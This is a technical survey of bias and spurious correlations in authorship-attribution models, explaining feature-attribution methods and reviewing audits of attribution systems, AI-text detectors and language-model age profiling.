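# Using Feature Attribution to Find and Correct Unfair Spurious Correlations in Authorship Models

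## How authorship models decide, and how their reasons are shown

Authorship analysis is the attempt to work out who wrote a text from the writing itself. Its two basic tasks are authorship attribution, which means choosing the most likely author from a set of candidates, and authorship verification, which means deciding whether two texts have the same author. Scholars used to do both by close reading and hand counts. Now a statistical model usually does the counting and returns a name, a ranking or a probability.

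An attribution model can only choose among the people in its candidate set. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) separates closed problems, where the true author is certain to be in the set, from open ones, where the true author may be missing. A model for closed problems always names one of the candidates, so it names the wrong person whenever the true author is missing. Misattribution means naming, or ranking highly, someone who did not write the text.

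### What the models count

Most traditional features measure small writing habits. Function words ("the", "of", "but") appear in texts on any subject, and people choose them without much thought, so each person uses them at a fairly steady rate. Much the same is true of punctuation. Character sequences, usually a few letters long, capture word endings, spelling and spacing. Grammatical features count parts of speech and the orders they appear in. Some of these features depend on subject matter, though ideally none would. For example, the sequence "vis" comes from "visit" and "visa" whatever the writer's style. The feature types that Huang and colleagues list also include topics and specialist vocabulary.

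One common design feeds a list of such features to a classifier. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, took about 5,000 words of comments from each Reddit user, computed a reduced version of "writeprints" (an established set of style features) and trained a logistic regression on them. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. With 16 candidate authors, the model picked the right one for roughly 70% of comments. Anyone can read the weights, so this design is fairly easy to inspect.

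Training a model to choose among fixed candidates is awkward when there are thousands, because adding a candidate means training again. For large pools, researchers mostly use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. Training usually pulls texts by the same author together and pushes texts by different authors apart. *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution* (Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian, 2025) describes how attribution then works. The system embeds the questioned text and each candidate's known writing, then ranks the candidates by cosine similarity to the questioned text (how nearly the two lists of numbers point in the same direction). In one of the paper's pools, which held 111,396 Reddit authors, the best of five models ranked the true author in the top eight for 82% of queries, and the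 worst did so for 8%. For verification, the system judges two texts to be by the same author if their similarity exceeds a threshold.

Embeddings are harder to interpret because no single number in them stands for commas or for "however", so there are no feature weights to read. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) takes a newer approach that is similarly hard to interpret. It derives one score for both attribution and verification from the probabilities that a large language model assigns to texts.

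Police and forensic linguists use authorship analysis on threats and in criminal investigations, including murders that the killer disguised as suicide. Platforms use it to find sock puppets, which are extra accounts one person runs under other names. It can also be used against people who have good reason to stay anonymous. Wyss and Overdorf give the example of a company that compares an anonymous complaint on Reddit with its employees' writing. Someone wrongly identified as the author can lose an account, a job or a reputation. In an investigation the harm starts earlier, because, as Alipoormolabashi and colleagues point out, just being a suspect brings scrutiny.

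### Bad reasons and unfair errors

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sound reason for the decision. For example, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier trained to distinguish newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. Its 94% accuracy on held-out messages made it look trustworthy, but it relied on words like "Posting", which came from message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When the headers were removed, the classifier relied on the names of prolific posters instead.

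A proxy is a feature that stands in for a protected trait because the two occur together. For instance, a regional spelling can stand in for nationality even when the model is never given anyone's nationality. Some spurious features are not proxies. "Posting", for example, is left over from data collection, and relying on it is bad engineering but not obviously unfair to any group.

Fairness has two meanings that are easily confused. Group fairness means similar error rates for different groups of people. Individual fairness means similar treatment of similar individuals, regardless of group. Alipoormolabashi and colleagues use an individual notion, in which every author in the pool should have the same risk of ranking highly for texts by somebody else, and they use no demographic data. A system can meet one standard and fail the other. For example, it might misidentify men and women equally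 often but still put the same man on every shortlist.

### A real case: detectors of machine-written text

Detecting machine-written text is an attribution problem with two candidates, human and machine. A false positive means a student is accused of not writing an essay she wrote herself.

The study that made the problem famous is by now history. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL English exam, which they took from a Chinese educational forum, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average the detectors flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones. All seven agreed on 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of them. (That last figure gets garbled in retelling: *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) attributes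 it to a single detector.)

Liang and colleagues attributed the difference to perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the words of a text. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, and so does English with a limited vocabulary. The average false-positive rate on the TOEFL essays fell to 11.77% after they had ChatGPT enrich the word choice, and the rate on the American essays rose to 56.65% after they had it simplify them. These results support the explanation better than the comparison between the two groups does, because the groups also differed in age, country and assignment. However, the sample was small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019.

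Larger audits have since supported part of this picture and made the rest less clear. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American school students. Most of the detectors were more likely to flag English-language learners' essays as machine-written, but usually only slightly. For four of them, the effect of learner status was statistically significant and large enough to matter by the study's own criterion. The detector with the widest gap in average score between learners and other students, 0.18, was slightly worse than chance at telling human essays from machine essays. The most accurate detector had a gap of 0.001.

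Stowe and colleagues also found the errors concentrated among non-White learners. Seven detectors flagged these learners significantly more often, while only one did so for White learners. This contrast needs some care because there were 9,443 essays by non-White learners and only 1,221 by White learners, and a gap is harder to establish in a small group.

Another way to audit a detector is to hold the author fixed. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, before and after professional editing. On documents from before ChatGPT, the detectors' false-positive rates for the unedited versions ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. Editing cut one detector's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%, so editing alone can change the rate in either direction. Because the study has no native writers for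 comparison, it can't show whether a detector that flags every manuscript is unfair to non-native writers in particular or fails on manuscripts in general. One of the study's authors also works at the editing firm that supplied the documents.

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), however, found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech in three kinds of detector in *Different Time, Different Language*. The non-native writers' texts were *less* predictable than those of native speakers, apparently because learners get Czech's complicated word endings wrong. A small vocabulary makes a text easier to predict and grammar mistakes make it harder, and which effect is larger depends on the language. Genre caused far more false positives than native language in the simplest of the three detectors, which flagged about 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

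Genre also confounds other group comparisons. In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) report that their strongest detector scored 0.27 on African American Vernacular English and 0.47 on Standard American English (on F1, a combined accuracy measure from 0 to 1). The same detector scored 0.92 on White students' school essays, so most of the drop to 0.27 has to do with the kind of text rather than the dialect. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) found that a detector flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from comparable general forums. The gap remained when they cut all posts to the same length, but they tested only one detector, from 2019.

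*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, argues that if regimented writing raises the machine score, part of a gap between groups may come from the conditions under which a group usually writes. Exam essays, for example, are highly regimented. The general claim that detectors are biased against non-native writers is therefore no longer safe, though it can easily be true of one detector on one kind of text. An error rate alone can't establish whether a detector is biased, because that requires finding out which features of the text produced the score.

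### Scoring the words

Feature attribution is the name for methods that score how much each input feature contributed to a model's output. An explanation of one decision is a local explanation. An invented example will show how the main methods work. A linear model chooses between two authors, A and B. It starts from a bias of −0.5 and adds 0.9 for each "visa", −0.4 for each semicolon and 0.3 for each "however". The text in question has "visa" twice, one semicolon and one "however":

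$$-0.5 + (2 \times 0.9) - 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2$$

The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, converts a score $s$ of 1.2 into a probability of 0.77 that A is the author.

The simplest method is to remove a word and score the text again. Without "visa" the score is −0.6 and the probability 0.35, so the model now prefers B. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025), in *Reversing Causal Assumptions*, write this as

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \setminus i)$$

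where $f$ is the model, $x$ the text and $x \setminus i$ the text without feature $i$. "Visa" gets 1.2 − (−0.6) = 1.8. This is cheap and easy to understand, but it fails when words back each other up. Imagine a model that outputs 1 if a text contains "visa" or "passport" and 0 otherwise. In a text with both words, deleting either one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero, although together they account for the whole decision.

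LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, removes many words at once. It makes thousands of copies of the text with random words missing, runs the model on each copy, and gives copies that are closer to the original a larger weight. Then it fits a simple linear model to the results. Formally, it looks for the simple model $\hat{g}$ that keeps the sum of two quantities as small as possible:

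$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g}\,\big[D(g) + C(g)\big]$$

Here $g$ runs over the simple models on offer, and $C(g)$ is a penalty on complexity, in practice a cap on the number of words. $D(g)$ measures the disagreement between $g$ and the real model $f$:

$$D(g) = \sum_{z} k(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ records which words it kept, and $k(z)$ shrinks as the copy gets further from the original. The weights in $\hat{g}$ are the scores to show. Their faithfulness, meaning how well they match what the model actually computed, depends on whether a straight line is a decent approximation in that neighbourhood. For a very crooked model it may not be, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting the quality of the fit along with the explanation.

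Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it jointly. The idea is to add the features one at a time, note how much each one changes the output when it arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the formula

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

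where $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ runs over every subset without feature $i$, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. In the "visa or passport" model, whichever word arrives first gets the full 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.5. That is a much better answer than zero. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that describe a decision as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores add up to the model's output, absent features get nothing, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. The drawback is cost. Twenty words already have over a million subsets, so real tools estimate the values from samples.

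A feature's score also depends on what "absent" means. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the Shapley value is the feature's weight times the *difference* between its count and its average count. Suppose texts in the collection average three semicolons. The one semicolon in the example then scores −0.4 × (1 − 3) = +0.8, which is evidence *for* A, because a typical text would have more semicolons. If the baseline is an empty text instead, it scores −0.4, which is evidence against A. Both scores are correct, but an analyst who doesn't know the baseline can easily get wrong whether the semicolon is evidence for or against A.

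Gradient times input is the quick option for neural networks. The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to a feature, that is, how fast the output would change if the feature changed slightly. Multiplying it by the feature's value gives

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In a network that reads words as lists of numbers, one multiplies each number by the slope of the output with respect to that number, then adds up the products for each word. This takes a single backward pass through the network and doesn't require deleting any words. However, the slope only describes how the output responds to small changes, so it can be tiny for a word that matters a lot if the output has flattened out.

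On the raw score of the toy model, with an empty text as the baseline, all four methods agree, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. On the probability they start to drift apart:

| Feature | Raw score, all methods | Probability, removal | Probability, Shapley | Probability, gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "visa" (twice) | 1.8 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| semicolon | −0.4 | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
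| "however" | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 1.7 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

The text raises the probability of A by 0.39 compared with an empty text, and only the Shapley column adds up to 0.39. With three features and a linear core, the differences between methods are harmless. Real authorship models have thousands of features, and the choice of method can change which words rank highest. For embedding models, the output to explain is instead the similarity between the questioned text and a particular candidate.

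### From one text to many

A global explanation summarises what a model relies on across many decisions. A common recipe is to compute local scores for $N$ texts, drop the signs and take the average for each feature $j$:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |\phi_j(x_n)|$$

Dropping the signs stops positive and negative scores from cancelling, but it also hides which author a feature favours. A bigger problem is that averaging can hide the influence of rare words. Suppose 2 texts out of 100 contain "visa" twice, for a score of 1.8 per text, and 60 contain "however" once, for a score of 0.3 per text. Then "visa" averages 2 × 1.8 / 100 = 0.036 and "however" averages 60 × 0.3 / 100 = 0.18. On the global list "however" looks five times as important, so an auditor who reads from the top sees a model that seems to rely on a harmless function word. Yet "visa" may have decided the result for the two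 texts that contain it. If both authors belong to the same small group, the average hides the kind of unfairness the audit is meant to find.

Other ways of combining word scores across texts also have weaknesses. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi, who studied comments by American football fans, took the median score of each word and left out words below a minimum count. With a minimum of 10, the list included "announcers", which was associated with winning because fans of a winning team were complaining about the commentary. With a minimum of 100, it was mostly plain words such as "catch" and "terrible". *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) traces the underlying problem to the local methods, which were designed to explain a single decision. A partial remedy is to average within groups of similar texts. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection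 in Dialogues* (2025) did this for chat messages, grouped by their function in the conversation, and the averages matched individual predictions better than dataset-wide ones. An authorship audit could group texts by topic or by the writer's background, if known.

### What to do about "visa"

Suppose that A is the only candidate who writes about migration. The word "visa" then predicts A very well in the training data, although it has nothing to do with how A writes. If B sends one email about a visa application, the model will attribute it to A.

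An analyst who sees the score of 1.8 can recognise a topic word, set it aside and use the 0.35 instead. This is case-by-case correction, in which a person overrules or edits one decision and leaves the model unchanged. It can protect A in one case, but the model will still point to A when another text is about visas, so A's safety depends on someone checking every time and being equally sceptical. An analyst who discounts "visa" for a sympathetic suspect but not for another introduces a new unfairness.

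Model-level correction changes the features, the training data or the training loss, which affects all later decisions. The developer could delete "visa" and retrain, add texts about migration by other candidates, or penalise reliance on topic words during training. This protects A in every later case, and it may protect migrants as a group if they write most of the texts about visas. But if the developer removes only "visa", retraining may shift the weight to "embassy" or "border", much as the names of prolific posters replaced "Posting".

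Neither kind of correction shows who wrote the text. The explanation shows only what the model relied on, and A may really have written about a visa. Of the −0.6 that remains without the word, −0.5 is the bias, which favours B regardless of the text. The other −0.1 comes from style, namely one semicolon and one "however". If A was the author, the correction has replaced a true answer with a false accusation against B.

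## Which writers are wrongly named: three audits

Correcting an unfair authorship model requires knowing whom it treats unfairly, and research on this is recent. Wyss and Overdorf, who released their audit of attribution on Reddit in October 2025 and published it in May 2026, knew of no earlier study of how an author's age, gender or native language affects the result. Alipoormolabashi and colleagues asked in July 2025 whether some individuals appear on shortlists far too often, whatever group they belong to. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested how well language models guess a writer's age from a few sentences. Each audit defines unfairness differently, so it's best to look at what each one measured before comparing them.

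### Reddit users, with the true author in the set

Wyss and Overdorf grouped authors by their flair, a short tag that members of some Reddit communities display next to their usernames. A language-learning community supplied 161 native English speakers and 250 non-native speakers. Advice and transgender communities supplied 2,991 women, 2,842 men and 1,149 people whose flair described them as trans. For age, they compared more than 160 Generation X users, born between 1968 and 1972, with more than 160 Generation Z users, born between 1999 and 2003. People can lie in their flair, and some of the gender tags may refer to sex. Everyone in the study had written at least 6,280 words of English in long comments, so most of the non-native speakers were proficient, and the results may not hold for beginners.

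The logistic regression mainly used 3,000 features, made up of 1,000 short sequences each of characters, words and parts of speech. A few others measured word length and vocabulary richness. Word sequences reflect a lot of the subject matter, which makes the results harder to interpret. Wyss and Overdorf left out misspellings because they are hard to compare across languages, but this may have hidden one of the more obvious signs of a non-native writer. They trained on each user's oldest comments and tested on ten newer ones, with candidate sets of 4, 8 and 16 people.

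They first checked whether the mix of people in the set affects accuracy. For a set of 16, they tried every mix from 0 to 16 native speakers, built ten different sets for each mix, and fitted a straight line to accuracy against the number of native speakers. They did the same for the other traits and set sizes. All the slopes were between −0.02 and 0.02, so they concluded that the mix makes no difference.

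That conclusion looks right for native language but is less convincing for age, because the slope is the change in accuracy *per author*. In sets of 16, the slope was −0.01 for each additional Generation X author. Even if the unrounded figure was only −0.005, the fitted line puts accuracy for a set of 16 Generation X authors eight percentage points below that for a set of 16 Generation Z authors. The effect is still modest, but the generational mix accounted for 19% of the variation in accuracy in those sets, the highest share for any trait.

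Next they compared how often the model misclassified texts from each group, using the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be larger than in another. No comparison was statistically significant at p < 0.05. Wyss and Overdorf acknowledge that this doesn't prove the groups have equal error rates. The test could easily have missed a small gap between generations.

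### Forced misclassification

When the true author is among the candidates, models make fairly few errors, mostly on texts that differ from the writer's usual style. For example, someone may be formal in a history forum and combative in a political one. In one set of four users that Wyss and Overdorf picked at random, misclassified comments had an average cosine distance of 0.95 from the average training text, compared with 0.84 for correctly classified ones. Errors on such unusual texts are weak evidence of who generally gets mistaken for whom.

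So they removed the true author from the set, which makes every answer wrong, and called this forced misclassification. They arranged the sets so that random guessing would be equally likely to pick someone with the author's trait or without it. If the trait is irrelevant, half of a woman's comments should be attributed to other women and half to men. A surplus in either direction means that the trait, or something correlated with it, influences who is wrongly named.

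In most cases there was a surplus toward people who share the author's trait:

| True author | 4 candidates | 8 candidates | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-native speaker, mixed native languages | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Native speaker, in the same sets | unclear | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Non-native speaker, one shared native language | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Native speaker, in the same sets | unclear | unclear | unclear |
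| Woman | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.05 |
| Man | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.05 |
| Generation X | p < 0.05 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Generation Z | no effect found | p < 0.05 | p < 0.01 |

The unclear entries come from contradictions in the paper, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions from them. For native speakers in sets of four with mixed native languages, the published table shows an effect but the text reports none. When the non-native speakers all share one native language, the published table shows an effect for native speakers at every set size, the text reports one only at 16, and the table in the October 2025 version shows none.

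The result for non-native speakers is much firmer. When they all shared a first language, the classifier mistook them for one another significantly more often than it did native speakers, at every set size. When their first languages were mixed, the two groups differed only in sets of 16. That makes sense if people carry over habits from their first language, since German and Spanish speakers would carry over different ones. Women and men did not differ in how strongly the classifier's errors were skewed toward their own group, and neither did the two generations. The forced tests in the table don't cover trans users.

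Wyss and Overdorf show the sizes of these effects only as boxplots. The table gives p-values, which measure the strength of the evidence against chance and depend on the number of tests as well as the size of the effect. A moderator therefore can't work out from the table how much more likely an innocent German speaker is to take the blame for another German speaker's comments. The pattern does seem robust within this dataset, because the same tests with character sequences alone gave the same results at lower accuracy.

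A wrong guess names a particular person who did not write the text, so the pattern of errors can be biased even if the classifier names the closest match, as it is supposed to, and gets the author's gender right. Suppose a platform bans a troll and looks for the troll's other accounts among 16 users, none of whom is the troll. The false accusation will tend to fall on someone of the troll's gender, generation or native language. This situation is realistic because an investigator on a large platform rarely knows that the true author is in the set. However, a well-designed system could answer "none of these", an option that forced misclassification removes. The test therefore shows who tends to be wrongly accused but does not measure how many wrong accusations there would be.

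### An index of who gets shortlisted

Sets of 16 are tiny next to the pools of thousands that Alipoormolabashi and colleagues searched with embedding models. Their Misattribution Unfairness Index, or MAUI, compares the resulting shortlists with random ones. Take $N$ candidates, $Q$ questioned texts and shortlists of length $k$. In a random ranking, each candidate has a $k/N$ chance of making any one shortlist, so over all $Q$ texts the expected number of appearances, rounded up, is

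$$E_k = \left\lceil \frac{k}{N} \times Q \right\rceil$$

Let $c_j$ be the number of times that candidate $j$ actually appears. Anyone above $E_k$ has an excess of $c_j - E_k$, and anyone at or below it counts as zero. Adding up the excesses gives a total that grows with the size of the test, so the index divides it by the worst possible total. The worst case is that the same $k$ people fill every shortlist. Each of them then appears $Q$ times, with an excess of $Q - E_k$. Hence

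$$\mathrm{MAUI}_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max(0,\; c_j - E_k)}{k\,(Q - E_k)}$$

which runs from 0 (nobody appears more often than expected) to 1 (the same people always appear).

For example, with 100 candidates, 50 texts and shortlists of ten, the expected count is 10/100 × 50 = 5. If five people appear 25 times each and nobody else appears more than 5 times, each of the five has an excess of 20, for a total of 100. The worst case is 10 × (50 − 5) = 450, so the index is 100/450, or 0.22.

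The same 0.22 could come from 20 people who appear 10 times each, since 5 extra appearances each also add up to 100. Those 20 people would face double the normal risk, which is very different from a few individuals being on half of all shortlists. Alipoormolabashi and colleagues therefore also counted how many authors exceeded various multiples of the expected number.

A random ranking doesn't score 0, because counts fluctuate. In the example, chance alone would spread people's counts around 5 with a standard deviation of about 2, giving an average index of about 0.18. That is close to the 0.22 from five people who appear on every second shortlist. The paper's larger tests have a similar problem. In the Reddit pool, the expected number of appearances in the top ten is only about 2.2 before rounding, so part of every model's score there is noise. Printing a random ranking's score next to each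 result would help.

### Five models on three datasets

The Reddit pool has 111,396 candidates and 25,000 query authors. Alipoormolabashi and colleagues added 9,000 bloggers, 2,500 of them as queries, and 20,000 fan fiction writers, 7,500 of them as queries. Of the five embedding models, SBERT is a general-purpose sentence model not trained for authorship. LUAR and MPNet-AR were trained on Reddit comments to place texts by the same author close together. The Wegmann model and StyleDistance were trained to represent style separately from content.

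The table gives the share of queries for which each model ranked the true author in the top eight, and then the index for shortlists of ten:

| Model | Reddit: found | Reddit: MAUI | Blogs: found | Blogs: MAUI | Fan fiction: found | Fan fiction: MAUI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 15% | 0.31 | 61% | 0.36 | 28% | 0.30 |
| LUAR | 82% | 0.12 | 97% | 0.26 | 53% | 0.25 |
| MPNet-AR | 40% | 0.17 | 96% | 0.23 | 30% | 0.25 |
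| Wegmann | 8% | 0.09 | 45% | 0.14 | 9% | 0.12 |
| StyleDistance | 9% | 0.15 | 68% | 0.22 | 16% | 0.18 |

There's no clear link between accuracy and fairness. The Wegmann model was the least accurate on all three datasets and also the fairest, which might suggest that fairness costs accuracy. But SBERT was the most unfair everywhere without being the most accurate anywhere. On Reddit, LUAR found the true author far more often than any other model and had the second-lowest index. On the blogs it was again the most accurate, and this time the second most unfair. A buyer who compares only accuracy would therefore learn nothing reliable about who gets shortlisted by mistake. (The fairness of a very inaccurate model is also not worth much. A system that ignores the text and shuffles the candidates is about as fair as possible by this measure.)

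Chance can explain some of the lower scores, but not the extremes. With SBERT on Reddit, 1,599 authors made the top ten more than five times as often as expected, which would almost never happen to anyone in a random ranking of that size. One author appeared 39 times as often as expected. The most extreme author on Reddit appeared 9.75 times as often as expected with LUAR and 4.5 times with the Wegmann model. These accounts belong to real people, and if a police force routinely used such a system, the person who appeared 39 times as often as expected would keep turning up in investigations that had nothing to do with them.

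### Why writers near the centre carry more risk

Alipoormolabashi and colleagues looked for the cause in the geometry of the embeddings. They averaged the embeddings of all authors in a pool to find its centre, then compared each author's distance from the centre with the author's average rank across all queries. The two were strongly correlated, with authors closer to the centre ranking higher for other people's texts. Because the queries were picked at random, distance should have made no difference, and every author's average rank should have been near the middle of the list. The Wegmann model came closest to this.

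Part of this follows from simple arithmetic. Scale every embedding to length 1, so that multiplying two of them (the dot product) gives their cosine similarity. Let $e_j$ be the embedding of candidate $j$ and $q_1, \dots, q_Q$ those of the questioned texts. The candidate's average similarity to the questioned texts is

$$\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} e_j \cdot q_i \;=\; e_j \cdot \bar{q}$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the average of the questioned texts. If those texts are a random sample of the pool, $\bar{q}$ lies close to the pool's centre. So the candidates who point most nearly toward the centre have the highest average similarity to everyone's writing, including writing they had nothing to do with. The effect is small when the embeddings point evenly in all directions, because then $\bar{q}$ is close to zero, and large when they bunch together.

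However, average rank is an indirect measure of harm, because moving from 60,000th to 30,000th in a pool of 111,396 puts nobody under suspicion. The top of the list matters more, and supporting evidence about it comes from outside authorship research. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (Nielsen and Hansen, 2023) studies "hubs", texts that appear among the nearest neighbours of a great many other texts. Hubs are common in data with many dimensions, and when the data form a single cluster, they tend to be the points near the centre. Most other texts then appear in few neighbour lists or none, because hubs fill the places.

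Their experiments used Sentence-BERT models, the family that SBERT belongs to, and showed that a text can be a hub for reasons unrelated to its content. One collection of newsgroup messages contained 268 entries that were empty or held only spaces. In one model, 252 of these were on no other message's list of ten nearest neighbours, while 10 were on more than a hundred lists each, even though a blank message isn't similar to a hundred others in any way that matters to a reader.

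*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) lists eleven known ways to reduce the problem. The best combination in Nielsen and Hansen's tests first reshapes each dimension of the embeddings into a standard bell curve and scales every embedding to length 1. It then counts two texts as close only to the extent that *each* is unusually close to the other, which gives less weight to a hub's closeness to everything. On the newsgroup messages, this reduced their measure of hubs by 69% to 83% in four ready-made models, and classification errors by 7% to 9%. On two other collections, where hubs were less of a problem, it made little difference to the errors. These tests all involved sorting texts by topic, but the method needs little compute and no retraining, so it would be an obvious thing to try on an authorship system, with MAUI measured before and after.

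Alipoormolabashi and colleagues found that, for all five models on both Reddit and the blogs, the writers who were easiest to identify from their own texts lay further from the centre than those who were hardest to identify. So the system keeps suggesting some people near the centre for texts they didn't write, and may well suggest somebody else when they did write one. These people may have an average style, but the study did not examine what their writing is like.

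### The shared-dialect problem

MAUI treats a random ranking as the ideal, which Alipoormolabashi and colleagues admit in a footnote is questionable. If the questioned text is in a regional dialect and five of the 100 candidates write in it, a competent system should rank those five highly, because the dialect is evidence. If many of the questioned texts are in the dialect, the five will be shortlisted repeatedly, and the index will count this as unfairness. A system could therefore lower its unfairness score by ignoring good evidence.

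They reply that a feature that helps attribution can still be unfair in an investigation, because a suspect's membership in a group shouldn't bring every member under scrutiny. Both points seem correct, since the dialect does narrow the field, but four of the five people in it are still innocent. The random baseline shows how large the burden on them is. Whether that burden is acceptable depends on what happens to people on the shortlist, because a second reading by an expert harms them much less than a police visit.

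The index also depends on which texts are used as queries. Alipoormolabashi and colleagues chose theirs at random, but the texts in real investigations come disproportionately from certain places and kinds of people, so the same model's index could be higher or lower in those investigations. The blog corpus includes the bloggers' ages and genders, but the researchers did not check whether the people shortlisted most often share an age group or gender.

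### A teenager who writes like an adult

Lee's audit is much smaller and concerns age. It uses handwritten answers to an extra-credit question on a community college biology final, which asked students what happiness is and whether they were happy. The three writers were a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. Lee chose their answers because they run against stereotype. The 17-year-old's is formal and cautious, and calls happiness a concept with numerous interpretations, while the 45-year-old's is mostly about season tickets for ice hockey.

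In July 2026, Lee gave all three answers to six language models and asked them to match each one to an age and gender, with a confidence from 0 to 100. Strictly speaking this is profiling, which means guessing a writer's traits, but with three people and three labels it works like attribution with a candidate set of three. Guessing at random would get a third of the labels right and would give the teenager's answer to an adult two thirds of the time. Without any information on where the texts came from, the models did as follows:

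| Model | Labels correct | Average stated confidence | Teenager's answer given to an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-4o (from 2024) | 25% | 86% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 90% |

The last three models were no better than chance overall and worse than chance on the teenager's answer, which they usually attributed to the 28-year-old woman. Across all the matching tests, only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and only slightly (a correlation of 0.12). Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. If an investigator using one of those three models sent only the low-confidence answers to a human for checking, the human would tend to see correct answers and miss the errors.

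Even the good results depended on a short list of labels. With labels, a model can identify the teenager by elimination, for instance by first matching the hockey fan. Lee also removed the labels and asked for an age, counting an answer as correct if its range included 17 or its estimate was within three years of 17. Claude Fable 5 was then right about the teenager 26% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 33%, and the three weakest models were never right in 42 attempts each.

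Small changes in framing also affected the results. Claude Fable 5 dropped from 94% to 69% when the answers were described as coming from a community-college biology final. This is odd, because all three answers came from the same exam, so the label can't help tell them apart. Calling the exam "a written survey" did not cause a similar drop. Adding a sentence about how writers adapt to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 63% to 84%, but had no detectable effect on the three weakest models. GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer in 15 sessions, which is arguably the best response to the question.

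### What the models said about their mistakes

After 603 of the sessions, Lee revealed the true ages and genders and asked the model to explain its choices. Only four explanations attributed the errors to the text or the set-up. DeepSeek V4's explanations sounded by far the most contrite. Of its 114 explanations, 108 began by thanking the user and 68 contained the word "stereotype" or a related word, compared with 18 of 96 for Claude Fable 5. Yet DeepSeek V4 had been the least accurate and most confident model in the blind test.

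This shows that a model can describe a bias fluently and still be among the worst affected by it. It doesn't show that DeepSeek V4 failed to learn from its mistakes, because the sessions shared no memory. The count also comes from a plain word search, which can't distinguish an admission from a passing mention. The model wrote its explanations after seeing the correct answers, so it could easily produce a plausible story whatever had happened inside it. That is a reason for caution about treating self-explanations as evidence of how a model decided, and about using language models to judge bias generally. Feature attribution at least starts from the model's behaviour, by removing the formal phrases, running the model again and checking whether the guessed age changes.

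Lee did not do that. Her explanation, that the models treat formal language as a sign of age, fits both the errors and the reasons the models generated. But the three answers also differ in subject, length and grammar, and nobody rewrote the teenager's answer in a casual style to see whether the models' guesses would change. With only three texts on one topic, the error rates can't be generalized to other writing, and without human judges, the study can't show whether people would do better. The signed originals have since been lost, so nobody can check the ages against them. The study is best read as proof that recent models can make such errors, even with high confidence.

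### Passing one test and failing another

A system that misidentifies men and women equally often can still put the same man on every shortlist, and one that shortlists everyone equally often can still select by gender. For example, with 100 candidates, half of them women, and 50 texts, half of them by women, a system could fill every shortlist of ten with people of the true author's gender, rotating through them evenly. Each person would appear exactly 5 times, so MAUI would be 0. But only women would come under suspicion for texts by women, which forced misclassification would reveal.

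The people at risk also differ. In the Reddit audit, they are innocent people who resemble the actual author in age, gender or language. In the embedding audit, they are people near the centre of the pool, who may have nothing in common with the author. In Lee's case, the writer is a teenager whose style doesn't fit his age. If investigators trusted a profile describing him as a 28-year-old woman, they could overlook him and investigate a woman of about that age instead.

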